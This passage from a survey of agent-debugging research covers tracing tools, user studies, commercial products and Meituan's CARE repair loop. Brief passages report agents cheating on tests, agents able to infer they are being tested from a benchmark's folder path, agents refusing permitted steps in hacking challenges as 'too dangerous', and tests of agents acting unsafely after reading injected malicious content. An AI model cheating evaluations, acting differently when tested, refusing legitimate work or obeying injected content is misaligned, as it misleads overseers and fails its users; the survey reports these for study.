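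The FORECAST tool runs passing and failing tests and records details such as variable values and the branches taken. It then lists, in order of execution, the conditions that best separate the failing runs from the passing ones. In one example, a function that should return the middle of three numbers contains a faulty line. Both a passing and a failing test execute that line, so its location does not explain the failure, but the variable y is smaller than x at that line only in the failing test.

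The researchers tested five coding agents on 300 bugs, with and without these cause chains. With the chains, the share of successful repairs rose from 48.5% to 70.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 31.2% to 56.1% for the open model Qwen3.5. Every agent improved significantly with both models, and the improvement persisted in repeated runs.

They also tested whether the explanation had to be about the right bug. Agents given the cause chain of a different bug from the same project repaired about as many bugs as agents given no diagnosis, so a detailed but irrelevant explanation did not help, unlike the wrong answers in the prompt-optimization experiments. Most of the gain from the correct chain also disappeared when agents received only its locations, or its causes in random order.

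The cause chains came from the developers' tests, which also decided whether a repair succeeded, but access to those tests accounts for only part of the improvement. RepairAgent could already run the tests without the diagnosis, and it improved the most when given the chain, from 44.3% to 89.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5. For another agent, which had no access to the tests, the researchers supplied the failing tests and their output instead of the chain. This produced only 40% of the improvement that the chain did.

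This method would be harder to apply to an agent's own failures. A conventional program usually behaves the same way each time it runs a test, so a condition that separates passing from failing tests is a useful clue. Two runs of an agent can differ in dozens of ways by chance, even when both succeed. A developer would need to run each task repeatedly to find differences that consistently accompany failure. The developer would still have to change the agent and test it on new tasks to learn whether any of those differences mattered.

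## Studies of developers using debugging tools

The coding agents in Smytzek and colleagues' study lost most of the benefit of a cause chain when they received only its locations. Researchers had found a similar problem with human programmers years earlier. A programmer fixing a bug must find the faulty code, understand why it fails and correct it. Many automated tools only find the code, and researchers usually score them by how high they rank the faulty line in a list of suspicious lines. That score is useful only if a programmer who sees the faulty line will understand the bug. Step accuracy relies on the same assumption about a developer who sees the decisive step.

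### Ranked lines and "why" questions

In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), Parnin and Orso tested this assumption, which they call "perfect bug understanding", on 24 graduate students. The students had 30 minutes for each of two bugs. In a Tetris game of about 2,400 lines, square blocks moved upwards when the player rotated them. In NanoXML, an XML-reading library of about 4,400 lines, a file with matching tags triggered an error message about mismatched tags.

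One group had a debugging tool for the Tetris bug, and the other had it for the NanoXML bug. The tool ranked the program's statements from most to least suspicious, using an established method that compares which statements run in passing and failing tests. Clicking on a statement opened it in the editor.

On average, the students fixed the Tetris bug in 12 minutes 42 seconds with the tool and 14 minutes 14 seconds without it. For NanoXML, the times were 20:16 and 22:30. Neither difference was statistically significant. Among the ten students who fixed both bugs, the tool did save time on Tetris, where the average was 8:51 with it and 14:28 without it. But Parnin and Orso chose these ten after the experiment, based on their results, so this is weaker evidence than a difference across all the students would be.

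Parnin and Orso also found no sign that a better ranking helped. They recruited ten more students and, in the lists given to some of them, moved the faulty Tetris line from 7th place to 35th and the faulty NanoXML line from 83rd to 16th. The students with altered lists were slower on both bugs, though with so few people the differences could be due to chance. Four of them got around the worse Tetris ranking by opening the third-ranked line, which was in the same function as the faulty one.

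The ranking may have mattered so little because most students who clicked on the faulty line did not recognize the fault. In the main experiment, ten students clicked on that line at some point, and only one then stopped using the tool. The other nine kept looking through the list for another ten minutes on average. Many students asked for the values of variables and an explanation of why a line was on the list.

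The tool may have improved the repairs in ways the times don't measure. The Tetris bug came from a wrong setting for the number of ways a square block can be turned. Several students without the tool, but none with it, left the setting alone and changed the rotation code until the symptom went away. A developer would make the same kind of repair by adding a check to the refund agent's payment step and leaving the search ranking unchanged.

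Parnin and Orso also review an earlier experiment on the Whyline, a debugger by Ko and Myers that answers questions about what a program did. A programmer can, for example, click on a shape on the screen and ask why it is blue. The Whyline then shows the statements responsible, and the programmer can ask about those too. Twenty people investigated two real bugs in ArgoUML, a 150,000-line program for drawing software diagrams. Those with the Whyline finished twice as fast as those with a traditional debugger.

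The Whyline starts from a problem the programmer has seen and helps them trace its causes, while a ranked list may mix unrelated lines of code. This could explain why the Whyline helped so much more than the ranked list. But the Whyline also has a more polished interface and lets people explore the program freely, so its success does not come from its answers alone.

### Editing a message and continuing the run

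Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, 2025) interviewed five developers at Microsoft to find out what agent developers lack. The developers were reading console logs of 50 to 100 messages or more and could not pause a run that was going wrong. To test a change to an agent's settings, they had to restart the whole task and wait for it to reach the point of failure. They often had to do this several times because the same error might not come back.

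The researchers built AGDebugger, which lists the messages that a team of agents exchange and lets a developer step through them one at a time. The tool saves every agent's state before each message. If a developer edits an earlier message, AGDebugger restores the states from that point, sends the edited version and lets the agents continue. In effect, the developer does counterfactual replay by hand, without a placebo. The restoration is approximate. For a web-browsing agent, it brings back the page address and scroll position but not everything that was running in the page. An overview shows each version of the run as a separate column, so the developer can see where the versions diverge.

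Epperson and colleagues tested AGDebugger in two parts with different people. In the first, six participants had 15 minutes to look for the errors in each of two failed Magentic-One runs, of 71 and 90 messages. They used the full tool for one run and, for the other, a version that had no overview and let them read the messages but not edit them. Participants spent about ten of the 15 minutes reading before they tried an edit. Five of the six preferred the full tool, although their descriptions of the errors were equally good with both versions. Six participants are too few to rule out a moderate improvement in diagnosis.

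In the second part, eight other participants received a summary of these errors and had 30 minutes to steer one of the runs to the right answer. Two succeeded. One told the agents to write code instead of searching the web, and the other told them to sort a table before reading from it. Of the eight participants' 24 edits, 14 made an instruction more specific, 5 simplified an instruction, and 5 changed the plan.

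The agents had consistently failed these tasks before, so the two successes were probably not just luck. But nobody attempted the same tasks without the tool, and some participants made five edits, each of which gave the agents another chance to succeed. Participants were often unsure whether an edit had worked or the model had merely happened to respond differently. Epperson and colleagues suggest running the same edit several times to find out.

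AGDebugger also lets a developer change an agent's system prompt or model, which would affect later runs. None of the eight participants tried this, because they were afraid of breaking an agent whose code they did not know well. The people who build and maintain an agent would have less reason to hesitate, so a study of outsiders could underestimate how much the tool would help them. The study measured only whether participants could rescue a failing run, so it does not show whether the tool helps developers fix the agent itself.

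### Stepping through a run

Hutter and Pradel adapted the conventional debugger to agents that write software. Their tool, AgentStepper, shows a run as two parallel conversations, one between the scaffold and the model and the other between the scaffold and the tools. A language model summarizes what is new in each message in one sentence, and the developer can open the full text. After every tool call, AgentStepper saves the code the agent is working on, so the developer can see what changed and when.

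The developer can also set breakpoints, which pause the agent before or after a model call or tool call. While the agent is paused, the developer can edit the prompt, the model's reply, the tool call or its output. Connecting AgentStepper to three existing agents required changing about 40 lines of code per agent.

Hutter and Pradel's 12 participants were computer science students, half of them PhD candidates. Six used AgentStepper and six read the raw logs in a code editor. In the first task, they had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about a run in which a coding agent got stuck repeating the same edit. The median score was 67% with AgentStepper and 64% with the logs, though Hutter and Pradel call these figures means in their abstract. The three-point difference is negligible because scores varied widely within both groups, mostly with how well participants already knew such agents.

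In the other two tasks, the participants had 12 minutes to find a bug in an agent's scaffold. Three of the five participants using AgentStepper found each bug, compared with one of the six using the logs. The researchers had excluded the sixth AgentStepper user from these tasks because they already knew both agents.

They report both differences as statistically significant, but the counts do not support this. Suppose the tool makes no difference, and four of the 11 people would have found the bug in either group. The probability that at least three of those four end up in the AgentStepper group is

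[C(5,3) × C(6,1) + C(5,4) × C(6,0)] / C(11,4) = 65/330 ≈ 0.20

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Researchers usually require a probability below 0.05. Hutter and Pradel used a different test, the Mann–Whitney test, but on these counts it gives a one-sided probability of roughly 0.08 to 0.10, which also misses the threshold.

Across both bugs, participants succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts with AgentStepper and 2 of 12 with the logs. A one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.048 and a two-sided test gives 0.074, but both tests treat two attempts by the same person as if they came from different people. If the true success rates are 60% and 17%, a study would need 20 to 25 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference on a single bug.

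The effect may well be real, because one of the bugs shows how AgentStepper could have helped. The scaffold of RepairAgent, a program that fixes software bugs, was failing to save the agent's changes to the code, even though the tool call returned a success message. Someone reading the log would have had to doubt that message to find the bug. With AgentStepper, participants could see that the code had not changed. This evidence is hard to get from the logs, and showing it required no automated diagnosis.

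Participants also reported less frustration with AgentStepper, averaging 2.4 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for those using the logs. The other workload ratings favoured AgentStepper too, although only three of the 15 separate comparisons were statistically significant. All the tasks used recorded runs, so the study appears to have tested AgentStepper's display and not its breakpoints or live editing.

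### Clearer pictures of a run

A study with more participants also found that a better display helps people read a run. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) built VibeTrace for the coding agent OpenCode. It draws the run as a flowchart, with an icon for each kind of action and failed actions in red. Clicking an action opens the matching part of the conversation. The user can also start a new branch from an earlier action with extra instructions.

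Twenty people who had used coding agents each answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real coding sessions. The questions were about what the agent had done, where an error was, or what had caused it. Each person saw five excerpts in VibeTrace and five as OpenCode's ordinary text output. They answered 95% of the questions correctly with VibeTrace and 76% with the text, and took an average of 44 seconds per question with VibeTrace and 100 with the text. Both differences are statistically significant, and the comparison is fairly strong because everyone used both formats.

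Real debugging is harder than this test. The participants chose from prepared answers about part of a session, whereas a developer with a failed run has no list of possible causes to choose from. The people who built the display also wrote the questions. Coloring failed actions red helps only when an action fails visibly, so it would not have marked step 4 of the refund run, where the agent opened the withdrawn policy without an error.

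*DiLLS* (2026) describes a tool that organizes a multi-agent run into three layers: the plans the agents made, the actions in each plan, and the individual operations with their logs. A developer can see which actions in a plan succeeded, failed or never started, and open only the ones that look suspicious. Some of this information comes from the agents' assessments of their own progress, given in response to extra prompts.

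In the DiLLS study, 12 people each diagnosed two failed Magentic-One runs, one with the tool and one with a chronological log. They had 20 minutes for each run and found an average of 3.67 failures with the tool and 2.25 with the log. Finding more failures does not necessarily mean a better diagnosis, because some of the additional failures may have had nothing to do with the wrong answer. Huang and colleagues found local errors in more than half of successful runs. Replaying the DiLLS runs with each failure corrected could have shown which failures contributed to the wrong answer.

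A display of a single run also can't show which of its features occurred by chance. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares several runs of the same task. A language model proposes milestones that the runs have in common, such as finding a share price, and the developer corrects the list. Then a diagram shows how many runs passed from each milestone to the next, how many failed, and how many recovered after failing.

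In a case study, one developer used InconLens on five failed attempts by Magentic-One to rebalance an investment portfolio. In the runs that stalled, the web-browsing agent kept returning to the same sites until a CAPTCHA blocked it. In the runs that got further, the agents had switched to writing a script to fetch the prices. The developer proposed that the coordinating agent watch for signs of a stalled search and switch to a script sooner.

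This is a specific fix for the agent, and it came from a difference between traces. But the researchers do not report trying it, and the developer had helped design the tool. Five other people then used InconLens on the same runs and reported a low workload, with no second tool for comparison.

*TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for studying agents that repair programs. The user labels how each thought, action and result relates to others in the run, for example as a repetition or a misinterpretation, and the tool draws the labelled run as a graph. Labelling takes a lot of work, and an earlier team that labelled 120 runs in a similar way needed months for the first round. Five researchers tried the tool and gave it a median rating of 5 out of 5 for being more efficient than raw logs, but Sajadi and colleagues did not time them. At least one participant gave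 the lowest possible rating when asked whether they could interpret the graph without guessing.

### Explanations written by a model

All these tools help people read a run, and some use a language model to shorten it, but people mostly have to work out the cause of a failure themselves. *XAgen*, by Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025), adds a judge's verdict. They first interviewed 12 people who work with teams of agents. One said a run could take ten minutes to finish before they could check a fix. Another wanted to know how much each agent had contributed to a run's success or failure, but had no way to work it out.

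XAgen draws the agents' workflow as a flowchart and lets users comment on each agent's output. A judge scores every output against its goal and any comments, and gives reasons for the score. Users can then edit the agents' instructions in the same window and run the workflow again.

Eight people each worked on two workflows that Wang and colleagues had deliberately set up badly, one for redesigning a web page and one for summarizing related research. Each participant used XAgen for one workflow and raw logs with a commercial monitoring product for the other, and each session lasted 20 minutes. Participants changed the agents' own instructions, so they were trying to fix the agents themselves, unlike the people who edited single messages in AGDebugger. The researchers collected only ratings and did not measure whether the edited workflows produced better results, but they plan to measure the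 accuracy of corrections in later work.

Participants rated XAgen above the logs and the monitoring product, and they liked the flowchart more than the judge. One participant called the judge's reasons "often quite reasonable" and sometimes more thorough than their own. Some copied the reasons straight into the agents' instructions, where any mistake would have carried over into every later run.

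In these studies, people who had a judge or a model's summary also had a new display, so the results do not show how much the explanation contributed. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) comes closer to isolating the explanation's effect. Ten software developers and ten people in other jobs, such as product management and design, each saw three failures of a coding agent. They saw one as a raw trace, one as a raw trace with an explanation from a general chatbot, and one as a report from Joshi's system. The report gave the cause of the failure, a diagram of the run and recommended fixes.

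| Measure | Raw trace | Trace and chatbot | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, cause correctly identified | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Developers, minutes to understand | 8.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Developers, quality of proposed fix (1 to 5) | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Others, cause correctly identified | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Others, minutes to understand | 12.8 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Others, quality of proposed fix (1 to 5) | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

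The middle column is the most informative because only the chatbot's explanation was added to the trace. The explanation appears to have helped developers identify the cause much more often and in less time. Developers did better still with the report, but it differed from the chatbot's explanation in its diagram, structure and content, so it is unclear which of these mattered.

There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Joshi produced many of the failures by limiting how many attempts the agent could make, sometimes to one or two. Of the 32 failures collected, 18 were classified as running out of attempts. The right answer for such a failure may simply be to raise the limit, which a participant could copy from the report's recommendations. Two experts rated the proposed fixes, but nobody applied them to the agent.

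The paper also reports planning failures inconsistently, as 43.8% of all failures in the text but one out of 32 in the table. Each of the ten developers saw one failure in each format, so if answers were marked simply right or wrong, the average accuracy for each format could be 80% or 90% but not 89%. The scoring must have allowed partial credit, but Joshi does not explain how. The study is therefore weak evidence that explanations help people find a cause, and even weaker evidence of how much they help.

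### Whether the repairs held

The table lists what the researchers measured for each agent debugging tool, except ratings of how much people liked it. A blank means they did not take that measurement.

| Tool | Understanding the run | Finding the error | Workload | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGDebugger | | Descriptions of errors | | Rescue of one run |
| AgentStepper | 14 questions | Two scaffold bugs | Questionnaire | |
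| VibeTrace | Multiple-choice questions | Multiple-choice questions | | New tasks, with simulated users |
| DiLLS | | Number of failures found | Questionnaire | |
| InconLens | | | Questionnaire | |
| TraceView | Ratings only | | | |
| XAgen | Ratings only | | | |
| Joshi's reports | Time to understand | Cause of the failure | | Expert ratings of proposed fixes |

None of these studies tested participants' fixes on new runs. The closest attempt is a separate experiment on VibeTrace, which can turn a user's correction into a skill, a short written instruction that the agent loads in later tasks. Yan and colleagues let the agent collect skills from 30 software bugs, then gave it 20 new ones, five times each. It succeeded in 68 of 100 attempts with the skills and 65 of 100 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The cost per task was 15.5% lower with the skills.

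No people took part in this experiment. The benchmark's tests determined whether each run had failed, and a program restarted the failed runs with a hint to look for the root cause more carefully and make a minimal fix. The hint was the same for every bug, so it contained no diagnosis. A real user might have understood the failure and given more useful feedback, or misread the run and taught the agent something false.

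One of the eight people who tried VibeTrace on their own projects made a correction that carried over to another project. The agent had built a web page in a style he disliked, so he went back to the point before it started coding and told it to agree on the design first. VibeTrace turned this instruction into a skill. In the later web project, the agent loaded the skill and asked about the style before building anything. This kind of result matters to developers, but it is a single example, and the correction concerned a design preference the user already had, so he did not have to diagnose anything.

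The evidence is strongest that people benefit from seeing a run clearly. VibeTrace's display improved people's answers about excerpts, and AgentStepper's record of code changes probably helped participants find a hidden bug. People like being able to edit and continue a run, but this did not improve their descriptions of errors in the AGDebugger study, and no study has measured how many more runs it lets people rescue. Joshi's study is the only direct comparison for automated explanations, and it has serious flaws.

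Researchers could separate the benefit of editing a run from the benefit of an explanation by giving all participants the same display of the same broken agent. One group would also be able to edit and continue the run, a second would receive an automated explanation, a third would have both, and a fourth would have neither. A fifth group would receive an explanation of a different failure, as in Smytzek and colleagues' experiment.

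Each participant would then make one lasting change to the agent, and the researchers would run the changed agent on held-out tasks. These runs would add computing costs but take none of the participants' time.

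## Debugging products and reports from agents in use

The tools in those studies are research prototypes. Developers can also buy or install for free products that record an agent's runs, look for failures and sometimes write a fix. Arize's *AI agent debugging tools* (2026) compares nine of them as of August 2026. Arize makes two of the nine and ranks one of its own best overall, so its rankings are less useful than its descriptions of features, which it checked against the makers' documentation.

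### From trace viewers to proposed repairs

The table gives two examples of each function:

| Function | Product | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Show a run | Langfuse | Displays traces, with scores, filters and dashboards |
| | Phoenix | Displays model calls, searches and tool calls as one connected trace |
| Group runs | Braintrust Topics | Sorts new runs by task, sentiment and issue, and updates the groups daily |
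| | Datadog Patterns | Clusters selected runs from live traffic |
| Rerun | Phoenix | Repeats recorded model calls |
| | Opik's Ollie | Reruns the agent on the input that failed |
| Suggest a cause | Arize Signal | Ranks recurring failures, each with traces and a likely cause |
| | Opik Diagnostics | Scans the past day's runs and lists each issue's severity, frequency and likely cause |
| Propose a code change | LangSmith Engine | Opens a pull request, a proposed change that engineers review before accepting it |
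| | Opik's Ollie | Edits the code on a developer's own machine, with approval for each edit |

A trace viewer can show only what the agent's code sends to it. In Wang and colleagues' LangSmith example, the developer adds small wrappers to the agent's functions, and each call then produces a record of its type, its content and the call that contained it. A function without a wrapper may leave no record.

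The two rerun functions are narrower than counterfactual replay. Repeating a model call shows how the model responds to an edited prompt, but not what the agent would have done next. Rerunning the agent from its original input regenerates every step, so the new run may succeed by chance.

LangSmith Engine, which was still in beta in August, covers the most steps of a repair. By default it scans an agent's traces every six hours. For each recurring failure, it writes a diagnosis, a code change, test examples and an evaluator, which is an automatic check for the same failure in new runs. If the evaluator detects the failure after engineers have closed the issue, Engine can reopen it. The team can then see that the repair has not held, which none of the developer studies measured. If the evaluator finds nothing, that is weaker evidence that the repair worked, because customers may have stopped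 making the requests that caused the failure.

Arize advises developers to treat generated diagnoses as hypotheses. A badly formed tool argument, for example, may come from the model, from an outdated tool description, or from scaffold code that changed the request after the model wrote it. Arize also suggests that buyers measure how often their engineers accept the proposed causes and code changes, but it gives no such figure for its own product, Signal.

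### A cluster of failures and an explanation of one run

Suppose the online shop's agent handles 1,000 requests in a week and fails 40. In the headphones run, it opened the withdrawn refund policy at step 4. The developer searches all 40 failures and finds that the agent relied on an outdated document in 14 of them, of which eight involved refunds, four warranties and two shipping rules. Deleting the old refund policy could prevent at most eight of these failures, while a better search ranking might prevent all 14. Either repair might have fixed the headphones run, but the 14 failures together give the developer a reason to prefer improving the ranking.

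The developer should also look at the successful runs. Suppose the agent used an outdated document in 24 of the 960 successes. That means it failed in 14 of the 38 runs that used one (37%) and in 26 of the other 962 (3%), so the documents probably matter. If outdated documents had been equally common among successes and failures, the cluster would have been a poor guide to the cause. The developer can also use the 24 successes to test whether a new ranking breaks orders that still fall under the old terms, and hold out some of the 14 failures to test whether the new ranking works.

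*Docent Agent* describes how Docent, a system from the research organization Transluce, uses a language model to name the main failure in each run, group similar failures, and keep dividing the groups until each is specific enough for a developer to act on. Docent's report cites the runs behind each claim. The system can also compare two versions of a model by finding the tasks where the newer one does worse and contrasting its failed runs with the older one's successes on the same tasks. Transluce used this to investigate why GPT-5.1 Codex scored below GPT-5 Codex on a set of command-line tasks. The comparison rules out differences in the tasks as the cause, but a model still judges from the text whether a given mistake decided the outcome.

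Clusters can mislead when they group runs by symptom. In Arize's example, a single search fault looks like three problems because it leads one run to answer from the model's memory, another to use an unreliable backup source and a third to run out of attempts. Runs with the same symptom can also have different origins. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the runs labelled "incorrect verification" had five kinds of origin. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* therefore has the model record why each failure happened before grouping the failures by cause. For attempts to open missing files, for instance, the model first records what the agent was looking for and why.

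Some evidence suggests that reports covering many runs help people repair agents. In *Insights Generator* (2026), experienced developers used such reports to improve agents' scaffolds. In one of its studies, people with reports from the Insights Generator tool did 14.2 percentage points better than people with reports from another automated method. But the groups had only six or eight people each, and everyone in a group read the same report, so one unusually good report could account for much of the gap.

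### Broken environments and tests

Searching many failures can also reveal that the agent was not at fault. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* reports a case from InterCode, a benchmark of agents' hacking skills. Docent found that GPT-4o tried to use software packages that the test environment lacked. Adding the packages raised its success rate from 68.6% to 78%, which removed about three in ten of its failures. GPT-4o is an old model, but the missing packages would have caused any agent the same trouble.

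This is good evidence that the environment had been limiting the agent's performance, because the packages were the only change. It is weaker evidence that Docent's explanation was valuable, because an engineer who searched the logs for "command not found" might have made the same repair. Docent would then have helped by finding the problem sooner, which a before-and-after score cannot measure.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, recommend ruling out such faults before drawing conclusions about the model. They suggest first reading some runs by hand, especially those that hit a limit or a tool error and those that succeeded in suspiciously few steps. A program or a language model can then search the rest. In a similar example from Transluce's *Search and clustering*, the user selects only the failed runs and searches them for problems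 with the scaffold or environment.

In one of their own tests, Dubois and colleagues ran agents ten times on each of 40 hacking challenges and got unexpectedly low scores. Reading the runs showed that the agents sometimes refused to take key steps, often calling them too dangerous, or gave up halfway. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" caught a few refusals but missed many that were worded differently. The environment worked and the model may have had the necessary skill, so adding tools or packages would not have helped, but changing the instructions might have.

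A faulty test can also distort scores without causing any visible failure. Dubois and colleagues describe how researchers found that error messages in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, contained a folder path with the word "benchmark". Agents could have inferred from the path that they were being tested.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that an agent blocked by bugs looks less capable than it is. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also reviews transcripts to find agents that cheat on tests. Closing a loophole that allows cheating usually lowers the score, so a lower score after a repair can mean the repair worked.

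### What teams say they do

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* surveyed more than 1,300 engineers, product managers and business leaders in late 2025. It found that 89% of their organizations had some way to monitor their agents, and 62% had traces detailed enough to inspect individual steps and tool calls. Among those with agents in production, the figures were 94% and 71.5%. LangChain makes the monitoring tool LangSmith and ran the survey publicly, so people who use such tools were probably more likely to answer.

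KDnuggets' *The State of Agent Engineering Report Overview* reports that fewer respondents in the same survey, 52.4%, tested their agents on fixed tasks with known answers. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least 36% can monitor a failing agent but have no prepared test to show whether a repair helps.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) draws on 20 interviews with teams that had deployed agents and a survey of 306 practitioners. These teams made their agents reliable mainly through system-level design, and rarely through new algorithms. A diagnosis that names only the model's mistaken step may therefore omit the parts of the system that developers are most likely to change.

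Surveys and interviews can establish that teams use a practice, while repository records can show that a fix followed a report. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) discusses a study that matched reported problems with the code changes developers later accepted, and counted the lines those changes added and deleted. Line counts measure the size of a repair, but not how long it took or whether the problem came back.

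A team that sees fewer failures after a repair cannot be sure that the explanation helped. Over the same weeks, customers may have asked easier questions, the model provider may have updated the model, or other engineers may have changed a tool. Running the old and new agents side by side on live traffic would control for most of these changes, but it would not show whether the engineers would have made the same repair without the explanation.

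### CARE, a repair loop for customer service

The most detailed field report, *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), comes from Meituan's food-delivery service Keeta, which operates in seven regions. The company trained a 31-billion-parameter model to replace GPT-5.4 in its customer-service agent. The new model handled part of the traffic, and the company responded to its confirmed failures by training it further or repairing other parts of the system.

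An outside model first looks for suspicious conversations. It receives the messages, tool results, order status and company rules, but not which model wrote the replies or how they were rated. A second stage analyses the case, and an independent reviewer checks the analysis. A case does not count as a failure just because the customer was unhappy. In one case, a frustrated customer never learned the status of a refund, but the reviewer found no fault. The order lookup had returned nothing, and the agent's instructions then allowed it only to ask which order the customer meant.

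CARE then assigns each confirmed failure a cause, which determines the repair:

| Cause | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It repeats the error with the same context and working tools | Train the model |
| Instructions | They are wrong, ambiguous or inconsistent | Revise them |
| Tool or scaffold | It passes on data wrongly or sends a request to the wrong place | Repair the code |
| Inspection | The verdict lacks support, or reviewers disagree | Discard the verdict and adjust the inspection |
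| Infrastructure | A timeout, missing file or failed write | Restore the service |

Where possible, CARE replays the case and separately varies the model, the instructions, and the tools or scaffold. For the refund agent, it would try another model with the same prompt and search tool, then the original model with an instruction to check dates, then the original model and prompt with a corrected search ranking. If all three led to a refund of $120, the replays would have found three possible repairs without isolating a cause. In such cases, CARE records several causes or "unknown" and keeps the failure out of the training data. A recent change to the instructions does not count as the cause merely because the failure came after it.

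One published case shows why this is difficult. A customer in Saudi Arabia had paid for desserts from one merchant, but the agent looked up an older order from another. When the customer corrected it, the agent acknowledged the correction, then showed the older order again for confirmation. The model had ignored the correction, and the lookup tool had also kept returning the older order. Training the model would not repair the tool, and the model may still ignore other corrections once the tool works. Jiang and colleagues do not say which cause CARE assigned.

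If CARE attributes a failure to the model, it cuts the conversation at the model's first unacceptable action:

t* = min { t : aₜ is not in A*(hₜ, c) }

Here aₜ is the action at step t, hₜ is everything the model could see at that point, c is the set of instructions and tools in effect, and A* is the set of acceptable actions. Unlike most definitions of the decisive step, this one does not require that correcting the action would rescue the run. It also judges the action by what the agent could have known at the time. For example, if a tool had reported only that a courier had not collected the food, the corrected reply could not include a status that became available later. If the first fault lies in a tool, CARE does not train on the model's later mistakes, because they followed from bad information.

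Another model writes the smallest acceptable correction, and a separate check accepts or rejects it. In training, a frozen copy of the customer-service model is given the diagnosis and the correction. The customer-service model learns to match the copy's word choices without being given either one.

Jiang and colleagues report results for the initial model, V0, and five later versions. The first two measures come from 559 simulated cases kept separate from the failures used in training. The last is the share of customers who gave four or five stars, minus the share who gave GPT-5.4 those ratings in the same period.

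| Version | Simulated cases passed | Conversations with a confirmed fault | Satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.0% | 6.42% | −4.6 |
| V1 | 93.1% | 4.35% | −8.0 |
| V2 | 94.6% | 4.72% | −4.9 |
| V3 | 95.3% | 4.47% | −3.1 |
| V4 | 95.2% | 4.11% | +0.3 |
| V5 | 94.1% | 1.97% | +1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 4.60% | |

Confirmed faults fell from about 36 conversations in V0 to 11 in V5, too large a drop to be sampling error. The changes between V1 and V4 are small enough that sampling error could explain them. Customer satisfaction ended about the same as with GPT-5.4, since neither of the last two differences is statistically significant. The reported p-values imply that the improvement from V0 to V5 was between zero and 13 points.

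The satisfaction figures are unusually good evidence for a field report because both models served customers at the same time, with the same scaffold changes. The trend in the simulated results is harder to interpret because engineers also repaired the scaffold between versions, so training may not account for all of it.

Fixing the agent required a suitable training method as well as a correct diagnosis. Jiang and colleagues trained V4 on the same corrections with two other methods. The first produced a model that called tools without stopping, and the second produced one that immediately handed almost every customer to a human. The second model's rate of confirmed faults was 1.88%, slightly below V5's, because it made so few decisions, but it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases.

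These comparisons changed the training method but kept the diagnoses the same, so they do not show how much the diagnoses contributed. To measure that, Jiang and colleagues could repeat the training with the corrections alone, or with each correction paired with the diagnosis of a different failure. They do not report how often CARE assigns the right cause, or how many failures it passed to engineers as faults in tools or instructions.

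## Explanations that are plausible but wrong

A wrong diagnosis can quote real steps from a trace, use the right technical terms and recommend a sensible fix. In the refund run, the agent opened a withdrawn policy at step 4 because the search tool ranked it above the current one, and then paid $90 instead of $120. A diagnosis of this run could mislead a developer in several ways, each needing a different check to catch it.

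### Four kinds of wrong explanation

The diagnosis may name the wrong step. Suppose a judge reports that the agent miscalculated the refund at step 8. This sounds right because the refund was wrong, but the agent correctly calculated $120 less 25% as $90. If a developer gave the agent a calculator, it would still refund $90.

The judge may also name the right step but give the wrong reason. Suppose it reports that the agent opened the withdrawn policy because the document store had no current one, when the current policy was second in the search results. The developer uploads another copy, but the search tool ranks it below the withdrawn policy too. Step accuracy would still count this diagnosis as correct. It would also count a diagnosis as correct if a judge trained on planted errors identified the step by where the agent's reasoning stops.

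Even a true explanation can lead to a fix that doesn't work. Suppose an agent failed to check a policy's date, so the developer adds an instruction to check dates. The agent can't follow that instruction if the search tool strips the dates from documents before the agent sees them.

A judge can also invent a cause for a failure that was due to chance. Suppose instead that the order of the search results varies, and the agent opens the current policy in 19 of 20 runs on the same customer message. A judge that sees only the failed run might write that the word "opened" in the message matched the old policy's section on opened goods. But the 19 successful runs had the same word in the message. If the developer rewrites the search query and tries again, the new run will probably succeed, which will seem to confirm the judge's explanation.

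A plausible explanation can be wrong even when it is based on thousands of runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp analyzed a collection of tests in which agents read malicious content and may then take unsafe actions. In 84.9% of the 9,199 unsafe runs, the content had arrived in a response from an online service. Because 84.6% of the test tasks delivered the content that way, this pattern may only reflect how the tests were built, rather than agents trusting such responses too much.

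A successful repair doesn't prove that the explanation behind it was right. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models choose settings for a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, and for the training of another model, and explain their choices. On the compiler task, their actions succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right. On the training task, their explanations were right 30 points more often than their actions succeeded. Chacón Sartori attributes the reversal to how much of the mechanism the models could observe in each task. That is hard to establish from only two tasks, which differ in many other ways.

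### Right service, unsupported reason

Cloud outages are good for testing explanations because researchers can cause a fault deliberately, so they know where it began and how it spread. Large online applications often consist of many small programs, called services, that call one another. A fault in one service may first appear in another, and an engineer has to trace it back through monitoring data.

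The *OpenRCA* benchmark contains 335 failures from three enterprise systems and scores models only on the cause they name. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds the path by which each fault spread, for 500 cases. On average, 11 models named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases, but connected it to the visible symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. If both figures are shares of all cases, about one in five correct answers lacked a supported explanation.

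Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, examined 5,000 diagnoses of faults in a train-ticket booking system. They compared the links in each agent's account, E, with the links along which the fault really spread, E*:

Edge F1 = 2|E ∩ E*| / (|E| + |E*|)

Suppose a failing disk slows a database, which slows the checkout service, which slows the website. An agent that correctly identifies the disk as the cause but links it directly to the website scores 0, because its only link is wrong. It would score 1 if it gave all three links and no others.

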